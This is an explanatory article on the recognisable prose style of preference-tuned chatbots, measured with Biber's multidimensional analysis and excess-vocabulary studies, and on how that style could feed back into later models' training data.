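# The writing style of preference-tuned language models and its effect on future training data

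## What are register and preference tuning?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. In one stage of training, called preference tuning, developers adjust the model to produce answers that raters prefer. Models trained this way tend to write in a recognisable style, with many abstract nouns, dense sentences, an upbeat tone and frequent use of certain words. People publish this text online, and developers collect online text to train the next models, so the style could in principle reinforce itself. Separately, it could make writing in general more uniform.

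Two invented passages about growing vegetables show the contrast. One neighbour might say this to another over a fence:

> We had another go at the allotment this year. Didn't really work, did it? I put the beans in too early and the slugs had the lot. You'd think I'd know by now. Courgettes went mad though, I've got about nine in the fridge. Do you want some?

A chatbot might produce this on the same subject:

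> Allotment gardening offers a rewarding blend of patience and discovery. While early planting can leave young beans vulnerable to slugs, each setback serves as a valuable reminder of the intricate relationship between timing and growth, fostering resilience and a deeper appreciation of the changing seasons.

The passages are about the same length. The neighbour uses "I", "we" or "you" six times and asks two questions, while the chatbot passage has none of these pronouns and no questions. It relies on nouns, several of them made from verbs or adjectives (discovery, growth, appreciation, resilience), and ends with a participial clause using "fostering". It doesn't describe anyone planting anything or include a detail comparable to the neighbour's nine courgettes.

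In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave several models the first 500 or so words of thousands of human texts, asked them to continue in the same style, and compared the results with what the human had written next. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, nominalizations (nouns like "appreciation") at 2.1 times, and the word "intricate" at 119 times.

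### Register, genre, style and dialect

Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* defines a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, such as conversation, news reporting or academic prose. To describe a register, a linguist sets out the situation, counts the linguistic features that are common in it, and explains how those features serve the situation. Friends walking to a restaurant talk to each other about their own lives, so they say "I" and "you" and ask questions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and normally leaves out her own life, so she uses "I", "you" and questions much less. Registers can be broad, like academic prose, or narrow, like the methods sections of medical research articles.

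A single feature rarely identifies a register. Conversation and news both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. One text therefore proves little, and describing a register takes a sample large enough to represent it. The word "intricate" in a student's essay doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it, even if chatbots use the word more often on average.

Register is distinct from genre, style and dialect. Genre is the conventional structure of a whole text, such as how a letter opens and closes, and a genre feature may occur only once. Biber and Conrad use "style" for features that serve no particular function in the situation and reflect the taste of an author or a period. A dialect belongs to a group of speakers, such as the people of one region or social class.

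Chatbot prose does not fit this scheme neatly. Some of it is functional, since an assistant is answering a stranger who doesn't share its surroundings and it makes sense to spell things out. But Reinhart and colleagues found the noun-heavy manner even when the models were continuing informal speech, and a habit that persists across situations looks more like a personal style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) coins the word "aidiolect" for the manner of a particular chatbot, after "idiolect", one person's way of speaking, but adds that most models lean in similar directions. "Register" is still the more useful term for what the models have in common, because linguists already have methods for measuring registers and because the prose originates in one situation, the helpful answer to a request, and carries over into others.

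### How developers make an assistant

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a stray note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

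Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model, and a released assistant that has been through it is called an instruction-tuned model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts the next token, but its training text is now prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. The pattern goes back to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from shortly before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to label data and write example answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

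Imitation gives the model an answer to copy and no sign of which other answers would be worse. Preference tuning supplies that comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process runs as follows:

1. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives any answer a single score.
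3. The assistant generates answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. During that step, a penalty grows as the assistant moves away from the reference model, normally the SFT model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the assistant may settle on single high-scoring answers.

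Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same mathematical objective as RLHF but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, along with preferences too subtle to write down as rules. He thinks post-training as a whole does more than change style, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a model's scores on a wide range of reasoning tests. But preference tuning is an obvious possible cause of the way models write, because raters judge whole answers and see their tone and layout.

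Preference pairs can also be made without human raters. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how it made the pairs for the latest family. In many pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected answer from a very small one. For others, a GPT model acted as judge. Both methods favoured length, because large models write longer answers and the judge tended to prefer longer answers. To keep its Instruct assistants from learning to be wordy, the team limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in their chat data. Length is easy to correct because it is easy to measure, but a model can learn any other habit that separates chosen from rejected answers in the same way, and nobody may be measuring it.

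A further stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper, defines this method as reinforcement learning in which a fixed, rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model. A rule that compares a final number with the correct one does not directly reward particular wording, although the text around the number can still change during training.

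Training recipes have gained stages since InstructGPT. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes developers who train specialist models and then transfer their skills into a single model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Comparing the style of a base model with that of the finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages.

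### Why text published today can enter later models

A base model is trained on a body of text called its pretraining corpus. Most of this text usually comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages built from repeated crawls. Olmo 3 is one of the few models for which outsiders can follow the whole process. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. They removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. Common Crawl pages made up 76.1 per cent of the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 per cent.

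The last snapshot dates from the end of December 2024, 25 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anybody could post chatbot text during those months, and none of the filters above tests for machine authorship. The team later scored each page with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of ChatGPT conversations, so pages that read like chatbot answers could plausibly score higher. A page from late 2024 could help to train a model that came out about a year later.

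Researchers who use base models as a stand-in for untouched human language have to account for chatbot text that may be in the training data. Milička and colleagues note that nobody can rule this out for newer base models such as Llama. For a cleaner comparison, they used davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, which they likened to "pre-nuclear steel", metal made before atomic tests contaminated the supply. Developers may also add instruction data deliberately, as Ettinger and colleagues did in the last phases of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. If a base model already leans towards chatbot prose, comparing it with the assistant will understate how much the assistant's style differs from human writing.

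### A shift in the average and a loss of variation

The complaint that chatbots make all writing sound the same combines the claim that the average style has changed with the claim that texts now differ less from each other, which researchers call homogenization. The invented figures below show how chatbots could change the average sentence length in each of five texts written by different people.

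| Set of five texts | Words per sentence in each text | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 16 | 5.7 |
| Shift only | 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 | 22 | 5.7 |
| Narrowing only | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Shift and narrowing | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 22 | 1.4 |

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a text from the mean. After a pure shift, sentences are longer but the writers differ from each other as much as before. A pure narrowing reduces the standard deviation without moving the mean, so a study that compared only averages would miss it. The rates that Reinhart and colleagues report for GPT-4o, such as 5.3 times as many participial clauses, are averages, so they would be the same whether the model's texts were all alike or varied as much as human ones.

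Measured variation also depends on which texts are compared. If the original five writers keep their sentence lengths and we add five identical chatbot texts averaging 30 words per sentence, the mean of all ten rises to 23 and the standard deviation rises from 5.7 to 8.1, even though half the texts are now identical. A web filling up with uniform text can therefore look more varied for a while, if that text differs enough from what was there before.

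### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse happens when a single model's answers shrink to a few typical ones. It can be detected by giving the model the same prompt many times. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 models. By their measure of meaning, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and the finished assistants' to about 1.8. The wording often stayed as varied as before or became more so, so counting different phrases would have missed the loss. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in the older OLMo-2-7B fell at every stage from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final release. Some of this narrowing is welcome, since answers to an arithmetic problem should agree, but it is harder to defend in short stories.

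Model collapse happens over a succession of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Karouzos and colleagues, citing Shumailov and others, describe it as a progressive disappearance of the tails, meaning the rare things a model can produce. Chance alone can start the process. An expression that occurs in one text out of 10,000 will be missing from a random sample of 5,000 texts about 61 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on that sample would have no example of it. Model collapse doesn't require preference tuning, so it could also happen in a succession of base models. An assistant with severe mode collapse does no harm to later models if its answers never enter their training data.

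### From tuning to retraining

Preference tuning and training on web text together make a feedback loop possible, though each step in the loop needs its own evidence. Tuning gives assistants a register, people publish what the assistants write, developers collect those pages as training data, and the next base model learns some of the register before any preference tuning.

Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 used most stylistic features at close to human rates while the instruction-tuned versions did not, so the style seems to arise after pretraining. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning. The style's effect on future training data depends on how much chatbot text people post, how heavily they edit it first, how much of it survives filtering, and how much human writing is in the same corpus. The effect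 on the next assistant is also uncertain, because its developers will post-train it too, which could remove whatever style it absorbed from the web or add to it.

The register can also spread outside this loop. Ettinger and colleagues took many of the SFT answers for their Instruct models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so one assistant's style can pass to another without appearing on a web page. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also start to write like it, and their pages would then carry the register too. A new assistant that sounds like an older one could have acquired the register in any of these ways.

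## How does the register of chatbot prose differ from human writing?

To trace the chatbot register through web pages and later models, researchers need a measure that doesn't rely on subjective judgments of style. Single words are weak evidence because they depend heavily on topic, whereas grammar depends on it less. Linguists have a standard method for comparing the grammar of texts called multidimensional analysis, which Douglas Biber introduced in 1988.

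### Multidimensional analysis step by step

Some features of language tend to occur together. A text with many contractions usually also has many uses of "I" and "you", and relatively few nouns. Multidimensional analysis finds such groups of features and scores each text on them:

1. Software tags every word with its part of speech and counts 67 features, such as past tense verbs, contractions and "downtoners" like "barely". It converts most of the counts to rates per 1,000 words, so that long and short texts are comparable.
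2. The researcher standardises each rate, by subtracting the feature's average in a reference collection and dividing by its standard deviation there. Without this step, common features such as nouns would swamp rare ones such as questions.
3. A statistical technique, factor analysis, searches the correlations between features for a small number of underlying factors. Each feature has a loading on each factor, normally between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. On Biber's first factor, contractions have a loading of 0.90, first-person pronouns 0.74 and nouns −0.80.
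4. For each factor, the researcher adds up the standardised rates of the features with strong positive loadings and subtracts those with strong negative ones. The total is the text's dimension score.
5. The researcher considers what the features at each end, or pole, do for speakers and writers, and names the dimension accordingly.

*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the ratio of distinct words to total words as a feature because it depends heavily on text length.

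Biber analysed 23 registers of English and found six main dimensions.

| Dimension | Positive pole | Negative pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved: contractions, "I" and "you", verbs like "think" | Informational: nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns |
| 2 | Narrative: past tense, "he", "she" and "they" | Non-narrative: few of these |
| 3 | Explicit reference: relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalizations | Situation-dependent reference: adverbs of time and place, such as "now" and "here" |
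| 4 | Overt persuasion: infinitives, "will" and "should", clauses with "if" | Neutral exposition: few of these |
| 5 | Abstract information: passives, linking words like "therefore" | Non-abstract information: few of these |
| 6 | On-line elaboration, meaning information that speakers add as they go: "that" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" | Integrated information: few of these |

As an example, the table below shows four features from Dimension 1 for the invented passages about vegetables from the previous section. It counts nouns of every kind together, and its reference figures are also invented.

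| Feature | Reference mean (standard deviation) | Neighbour: rate and standardised rate | Chatbot: rate and standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 16 (20) | 83, +3.4 | 0, −0.8 |
| First-person pronouns | 25 (25) | 83, +2.3 | 0, −1.0 |
| Nouns | 200 (50) | 167, −0.7 | 356, +3.1 |
| Adjectives before nouns | 60 (20) | 0, −3.0 | 156, +4.8 |

Contractions and pronouns count towards the involved pole, and nouns and adjectives count against it. The neighbour therefore scores 3.4 + 2.3 + 0.7 + 3.0 = 9.4, and the chatbot scores −0.8 − 1.0 − 3.1 − 4.8 = −9.7. Real studies need longer texts, because one more contraction in the neighbour's 48 words would raise the contraction rate by about 21 per 1,000 words, a whole standard deviation. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) treat the counts as stable from about 400 tokens.

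### More nouns and fewer passives

Reinhart and colleagues used 66 of Biber's features in their continuation experiment. They had six models continue each of 12,000 human texts, which ranged from podcasts and film scripts to academic articles. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 at two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). Models sometimes refused or stopped short. After the researchers removed these cases, 8,290 texts had a usable continuation from every model.

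The instruction-tuned models all used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, as in GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". Their rate of nominalizations was one and a half to two times the human rate. GPT-4o used "that" clauses as subjects ("That the beans failed surprised nobody") 2.6 times as often as people did, and phrasal coordination, which joins words or phrases instead of whole clauses ("patience and discovery"), 1.9 times as often. It used passives that name no agent ("the shed was painted") about half as often as people did.

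These ratios can be misleading when a feature is rare, so Reinhart and colleagues also reported effect sizes, which compare the average difference with how much the texts vary. GPT-4o's ratio is higher for "that" clauses as subjects than for nominalizations, but the effect size is lower (0.77 versus 1.23). A high rate of nominalizations is therefore a more dependable sign that GPT-4o wrote a text.

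The instruction-tuned models also overuse particular words. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its outputs. Llama 3 70B Instruct used "unease" at 63 times the human rate and "palpable" at 47 times. Most of these words would be unremarkable in a novel, but the models also used them when continuing other genres, such as news and academic prose. The base models' overused words look more like accidents. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one output repeated the name 308 times.

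Reinhart and colleagues then trained a classifier to use the 66 features to identify which of seven sources, a person or one of the six models, had produced a text. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. It mistook only 4.2 per cent of the model texts for human writing, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. Making a model larger therefore does little to bring its style closer to human writing.

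Separating human texts from those of a single model was easier. Classifiers that consider features in combination typically reached 93 to 98 per cent accuracy. Simpler classifiers, which add up the evidence from each feature separately, did about as well on the instruction-tuned models but reached only about 75 per cent on the Llama base models. The base models therefore differ from human writers more in how they combine features than in how often they use each one.

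The classifiers did much worse on a different kind of text, research abstracts by the older GPT-3.5. Those trained on the output of instruction-tuned models still beat chance, while those trained on the output of Llama base models scored 50 per cent, the same as chance. Instruction-tuned models from different developers therefore share some stylistic features, but a description of chatbot style in one register may not hold in another.

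GPT-4o uses a lot of nouns, as academics do, but avoids the passives that are also common in academic writing. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same unusual mixture using a new factor analysis instead of Biber's dimensions. The study compared 100 human texts, half of them student essays and half Wikipedia entries, with 100 texts on the same topics by ChatGPT-3.5. Three factors extracted from 20 common features accounted for about half the variation.

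One factor separated ChatGPT's texts from both kinds of human text. It had nominalizations (−0.88) and phrasal coordination (−0.68) at one end and adverbs (0.59) and passives (0.54) at the other. Dentella and colleagues note that earlier studies of human registers have not regularly found this pattern. Biber derived his dimensions from human language, so they show where chatbot prose lies among human registers but can miss combinations of features that people rarely use.

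### How far models shift a text

People's style also shifts within a text. Milička and colleagues split texts from a corpus of British English in two and found that the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1, towards the informational pole. Their benchmark compares models against this natural drift.

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes the texts behind the benchmark, 500 in English and 676 in Czech. The models again continued the first 500 words of each text. Instruction-tuned models also needed an instruction to continue in the same manner and style. Without it, they tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it.

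For each dimension, the benchmark score is:

*b* = average of (human second part − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (human second part − human first part)

If a model's continuations average 6 points below the human ones on Dimension 1 and the standard error is 0.3, then *b* is 20. Milička and colleagues combine a model's scores on all the dimensions into a single figure by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root. Standard errors shrink as the number of texts grows, so the same stylistic gap produces a higher score in a larger corpus. The score also uses only averages, so it would not reflect a loss of variation.

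The benchmark covers 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. In English, most of them shifted texts in the same directions:

- On Dimension 1 they moved towards informational prose.
- On Dimension 3 they moved towards explicit reference, often by a large amount.
- On Dimension 5 they moved towards less abstract information.
- On Dimensions 2 and 6 they moved little.

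These shifts fit the counts from Reinhart and colleagues, since nominalizations belong to the explicit pole of Dimension 3 and passives to the abstract pole of Dimension 5. The small shift on Dimension 2 is harder to interpret. Participial clauses and the past tense both count as narrative features, and Nieth and colleagues found that most chatbots use more participial clauses but less past tense. These differences could partly cancel out in the Dimension 2 score.

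The base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched human style best in English. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of a human text. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on Dimension 3, where most models failed. Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 did very badly on some texts, which clustered around −30 on Dimension 1 however different the originals were. Milička and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with a version that continues text. The chat version changed the style of fiction on the first two dimensions but left news and academic prose fairly stable, so an average over all genres would understate the change in fiction.

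GPT-3.5 Turbo's style depended heavily on its instructions. Milička and colleagues ran the model with a one-line request to continue the text, then with the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one, and in English it fell to the bottom end of the ranking. Part of what readers recognise as a model's style may therefore come from the instructions set by the product they are using.

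Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, had no systematic effect. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it samples from its full range of probabilities. Most models wrote in much the same style at both, but the text-continuing version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well at 1 and came second to last at 0.

### Larger shifts in Czech

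Milička and colleagues also studied Czech, which has about 10 million speakers and makes up a very small part of most training data. They used a separate model with eight dimensions, which Czech linguists had derived from 137 features. The instruction-tuned models again tended to shift in the same directions. Their texts were more cohesive and kept more closely to one theme. They addressed the reader less, expressed less attitude, and dealt more with generalities and the future than with particulars and the past.

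The shifts were much larger in Czech than in English. Claude 3 Opus did best in Czech, with an overall score close to 40, and the worst models in English scored only slightly higher. The formula inflates the Czech scores because the Czech corpus has more texts and the total covers eight dimensions instead of six. If the stylistic gaps and the variation between halves were equal in both languages, the Czech scores would still be about a third higher. That is too little to explain why the best score was close to 40 in Czech but near the human baseline in English.

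It is unclear whether the Czech problem comes from scarce training data or from post-training. Comparing base and instruction-tuned versions would help answer this, but neither of the true base models could write usable Czech, as their output was repetitive or drifted into English.

### Writing for a situation

In a continuation experiment, the model gets 500 words of the style it has to match. Chatbot users more often just describe what they want, so Nieth and colleagues prompted models with descriptions instead. To get a conversation, for example, they gave the model the speakers' ages and occupations, their relationship and the topics, but no sample of speech. They tested seven instruction-tuned open models from 2024 and 2025, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families. The human comparison texts all predated ChatGPT.

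Their distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares two whole collections of texts. It starts by giving every pair of texts a similarity, which is 1 if all 67 standardised features match exactly and approaches 0 as they diverge. The squared MMD is then:

average similarity of two human texts + average similarity of two model texts − 2 × average similarity of a human text and a model text

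If people and models wrote alike, the three averages would be about equal, say 0.5, and the result would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If a model's texts matched the human average in style but were too similar to each other, the result might be 0.5 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.1. The measure responds to both a shift in the average and a loss of variation, but does not distinguish between them. Nieth and colleagues also measured variation separately, by adding up the variances of the 67 features.

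Two samples of 600 human texts from the same register differed by at most about 0.0025 on this measure. Every model's texts differed from human texts by more than that in every register. The table also gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that Nieth and colleagues trained to separate human from model texts.

| Register | Closest to human writing | Classifier accuracy | Variation between model texts |
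|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Qwen 3 | 98.8% | Greater than human |
| Introductions to research papers | Apertus 70B | 95.1% | Mostly less, but within the human range for Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| wikiHow instructions | Apertus 70B | 92.0% | Mostly less |
| Short stories | Qwen 3 | 92.3% | Mostly less |
| BBC news | Qwen 3 | 95.4% | Mostly less |

The models had the most trouble matching the human baseline in conversation. They all wrote dialogue that was less involved than real talk and overused a formal construction that puts a preposition before "which" or "whom", as in "the fridge in which I keep them". Conversation was also the only register in which their texts varied more than human ones, so a model's writing can be far from human style without being uniform.

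Every model used more participial clauses and nominalizations than people did in every register, except for the Qwen models in short stories. For a story prompt about how a Jeep had ended up in a rooftop office, the human writer's passage had two adjectives before nouns and no nominalizations, while Gemma 3 12B's had ten such adjectives and two nominalizations.

Not every difference made the models' prose drier, though. Their research introductions were mostly more narrative than human ones, while the human wikiHow articles were more openly persuasive than the models' versions.

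Adding up to three human examples to the prompt generally brought the models' writing only a little closer to human writing. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories and news reports became much closer. Rewording the prompt changed how far the models were from human writing but hardly changed their ranking, although Nieth and colleagues checked this only for conversation.

Registers can become more alike even when texts within each register vary as much as before. Dentella and colleagues tested for this with the frequencies of 27 common words, such as "the" and "that", which they reduced to two scores per text. Human-written student essays and Wikipedia entries differed clearly on both scores. When they told ChatGPT-3.5 to pretend to be a college student writing an essay, its essays were indistinguishable from its encyclopedia entries on the first score and only slightly different on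 the second. A plainer prompt for "a college argumentative essay" produced a clearer difference, but it was still smaller than the difference between the human-written texts.

ChatGPT narrowed the gap between two registers, but its essays were not consistently more alike than the students' essays. On one score, the middle half of the student essays covered a range of 1.62, compared with 1.23 for ChatGPT's. On the other, the ranges were 1.63 and 2.07 respectively. Dentella and colleagues found this surprising because 50 students had written the human essays and a single model had written the rest.

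### Separate styles within a common register

Different chatbots are also easy to tell apart. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a 2025 article by the linguist Karolina Rudnicka, compares hundreds of short texts on diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the opposite. Rudnicka also used Delta, which measures the distance between texts based on how often they use common words. A sample of one tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a distance of 0.92 from the full ChatGPT set and 1.49 from the Gemini set. The full ChatGPT set included the sample, so the match looks slightly closer than it is, but the gap is large.

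Even closely related models can often be told apart by their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier correctly identified 59.8 per cent of the time which of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 had written a text, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Reinhart and colleagues found that the GPT-4o models use more downtoners than people do and join fewer clauses with "and" or "but", while the Llama 3 models do the opposite.

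*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) reports the largest differences so far. Rudnicka and Juzek gave six models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, the same prompts on topics such as climate change and health misinformation, and compared the results with existing texts from six older models. In the essays on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30.6 contractions per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 Mini used 1.2. Contractions have one of the highest loadings on Dimension 1, so these two models would probably have noticeably different scores on it.

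Rudnicka and Juzek also analysed the 150 most frequent words in these essays. The main pattern, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of the variation, separated older models from newer ones, whichever company had made them. The older models made more use of words such as "individuals", "information", "significant" and "promote". The newer models used "because", "is", "but", "not" and "real" more often, which Rudnicka and Juzek read as a more direct and argumentative style. Mistral Nemo, the only model in the 2026 group that wrote like the older ones, dates from the middle of 2024.

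The noun-heavy register may therefore be partly specific to models from around 2024, although Nieth and colleagues still found the extra nominalizations in models from 2025. Rudnicka and Juzek found that newer models write differently from older ones, but they had no human essays on the same prompts, so they could not tell whether the newer models write more like people.

Other comparisons between generations disagree on whether newer models write more like people. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave one exam question to 240 people and four ChatGPT models. The models' essays had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones on all six measures, and the two newest models, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, differed most from people. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites a study of Japanese in which OpenAI's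 o1 wrote more like people than GPT-4o did. Essays can also each have a varied vocabulary while all drawing on the same words, as GPT-4o's frequent use of "tapestry" suggests.

The common register would be only a default, and would matter less, if models could take on any style on request. The base version of Llama 3.1 can continue a wide range of English texts in a convincing style, but chatbots do much worse when they have to write like a particular person. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers who wrote in a consistent style. They gave six recent chatbots about 2,100 words by each reviewer, asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style, and measured the stylistic distance between the imitation and the originals. Reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, compared with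 0.37 for reviews by different people.

| Model | Average distance from the reviewer | Imitations that passed as the reviewer's own |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |

On average, four of these five models wrote less like the reviewer than another reviewer would have. The sixth model, GPT 5.2 Pro, produced no successful imitations either. Gemini succeeded largely by copying. In each of two test conditions, its reviews contained about 700 sentences copied word for word from the samples, while the same check found 58 repeated sentences in the reviewers' own texts. Detailed instructions about style made little difference. A longer sample, or further training on one person's writing, might work better, but most users are unlikely to go to that trouble.

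The same experiment shows that chatbots can share a register and still have separate styles. Every chatbot imitated the same 100 people, yet a classifier could tell the six chatbots and the human reviewers apart about 87 per cent of the time. It correctly identified more than 95 per cent of the human reviews. The chatbots kept their own stylistic habits, and most of them also wrote in a style very different from that of the human texts.

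"The AI register" is therefore best understood as a set of tendencies that many assistants share to different degrees. When Rudnicka and Juzek compared essays by models with Reddit posts and Reuters articles, they found that human writers differed more from each other than models did, and that one writer's texts varied more than one model's. The human texts were on different subjects from the essays, which may account for some of the gap. If the result holds when the topics match, people who switch from their own prose to a handful of chatbots would write more alike, even if they chose different chatbots.

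## Which words and constructions mark chatbot text?

People who suspect that a chatbot wrote something are more likely to notice the word "delve", a sentence like "it's not just X, it's Y", or a lot of dashes than a high rate of nominalizations. These markers are cruder than Biber's dimensions and go out of date faster, but a simple search can find them, so researchers can count them in millions of documents.

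### Excess vocabulary

Statisticians estimated the death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing actual deaths with the number that earlier years would have predicted. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and worked out what share of each year's abstracts used a given word at least once. They then projected an expected share for 2024:

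expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

They left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it. If a word was becoming less common, they treated the change as zero, so the expected share never fell below the 2022 level. This makes their estimates of excess use conservative.

Suppose that 3 per cent of abstracts used a word in 2021 and 4 per cent in 2022 (invented figures). The expected share for 2024 is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 per cent. If the actual share was 10 per cent, the gap is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7. The ratio is better for finding rare words, such as "delves" and "underscores", which had ratios of 28.0 and 13.8 in 2024. The gap is better for finding common words, such as "potential", which was already too common to have a large ratio but had a gap of 5.2 points that year.

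Vocabulary also changes for ordinary reasons, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for every year from 2013. "Ebola" had a ratio of 9.9 in 2015, and "zika" had one of 40.4 in 2017. The number of excess words peaked at 190 a year during the pandemic and reached 454 in 2024. Without looking at the years, the researchers sorted these words into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably". The pandemic words were almost all content words, such as "remdesivir", whose sudden rise is explained by a new disease. Of the 454 words from 2024, 379 were style words, and two thirds of these were verbs. No event in medicine explains a sudden rise in a word like "showcasing".

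### From word counts to a share of papers

The gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that a language model wrote or edited. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and models caused the excess, they processed at least 5.2 per cent of abstracts. The true share is higher, because many processed abstracts don't contain the word.

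Searching for any word from a group, rather than a single word, raises the minimum. Kobak and colleagues tried two groups with no words in common. The gap was 13.6 points for a group of 291 rare words and 13.4 points for a group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably". They published the average, 13.5 per cent, as their minimum for 2024.

In August 2026, members of the same team published a tighter estimate. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from an equation for the share of papers that contain a word:

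*q* = (1 − *β*) × *h* + *β* × *m*

Here *q* is the observed share of papers containing the word, and *β* is the proportion of papers that a model processed. The word appears in a share *h* of the unprocessed papers and a share *m* of the processed ones. Solving for *β* gives *β* = (*q* − *h*) ÷ (*m* − *h*). The earlier trend gives an estimate of *h*. Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *β* is at least (*q* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*).

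In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. The 17-point gap is too low an estimate of the minimum share of abstracts processed by a language model, because a third of those abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Dividing the gap by 1 − 0.33 raises the minimum to 25 per cent.

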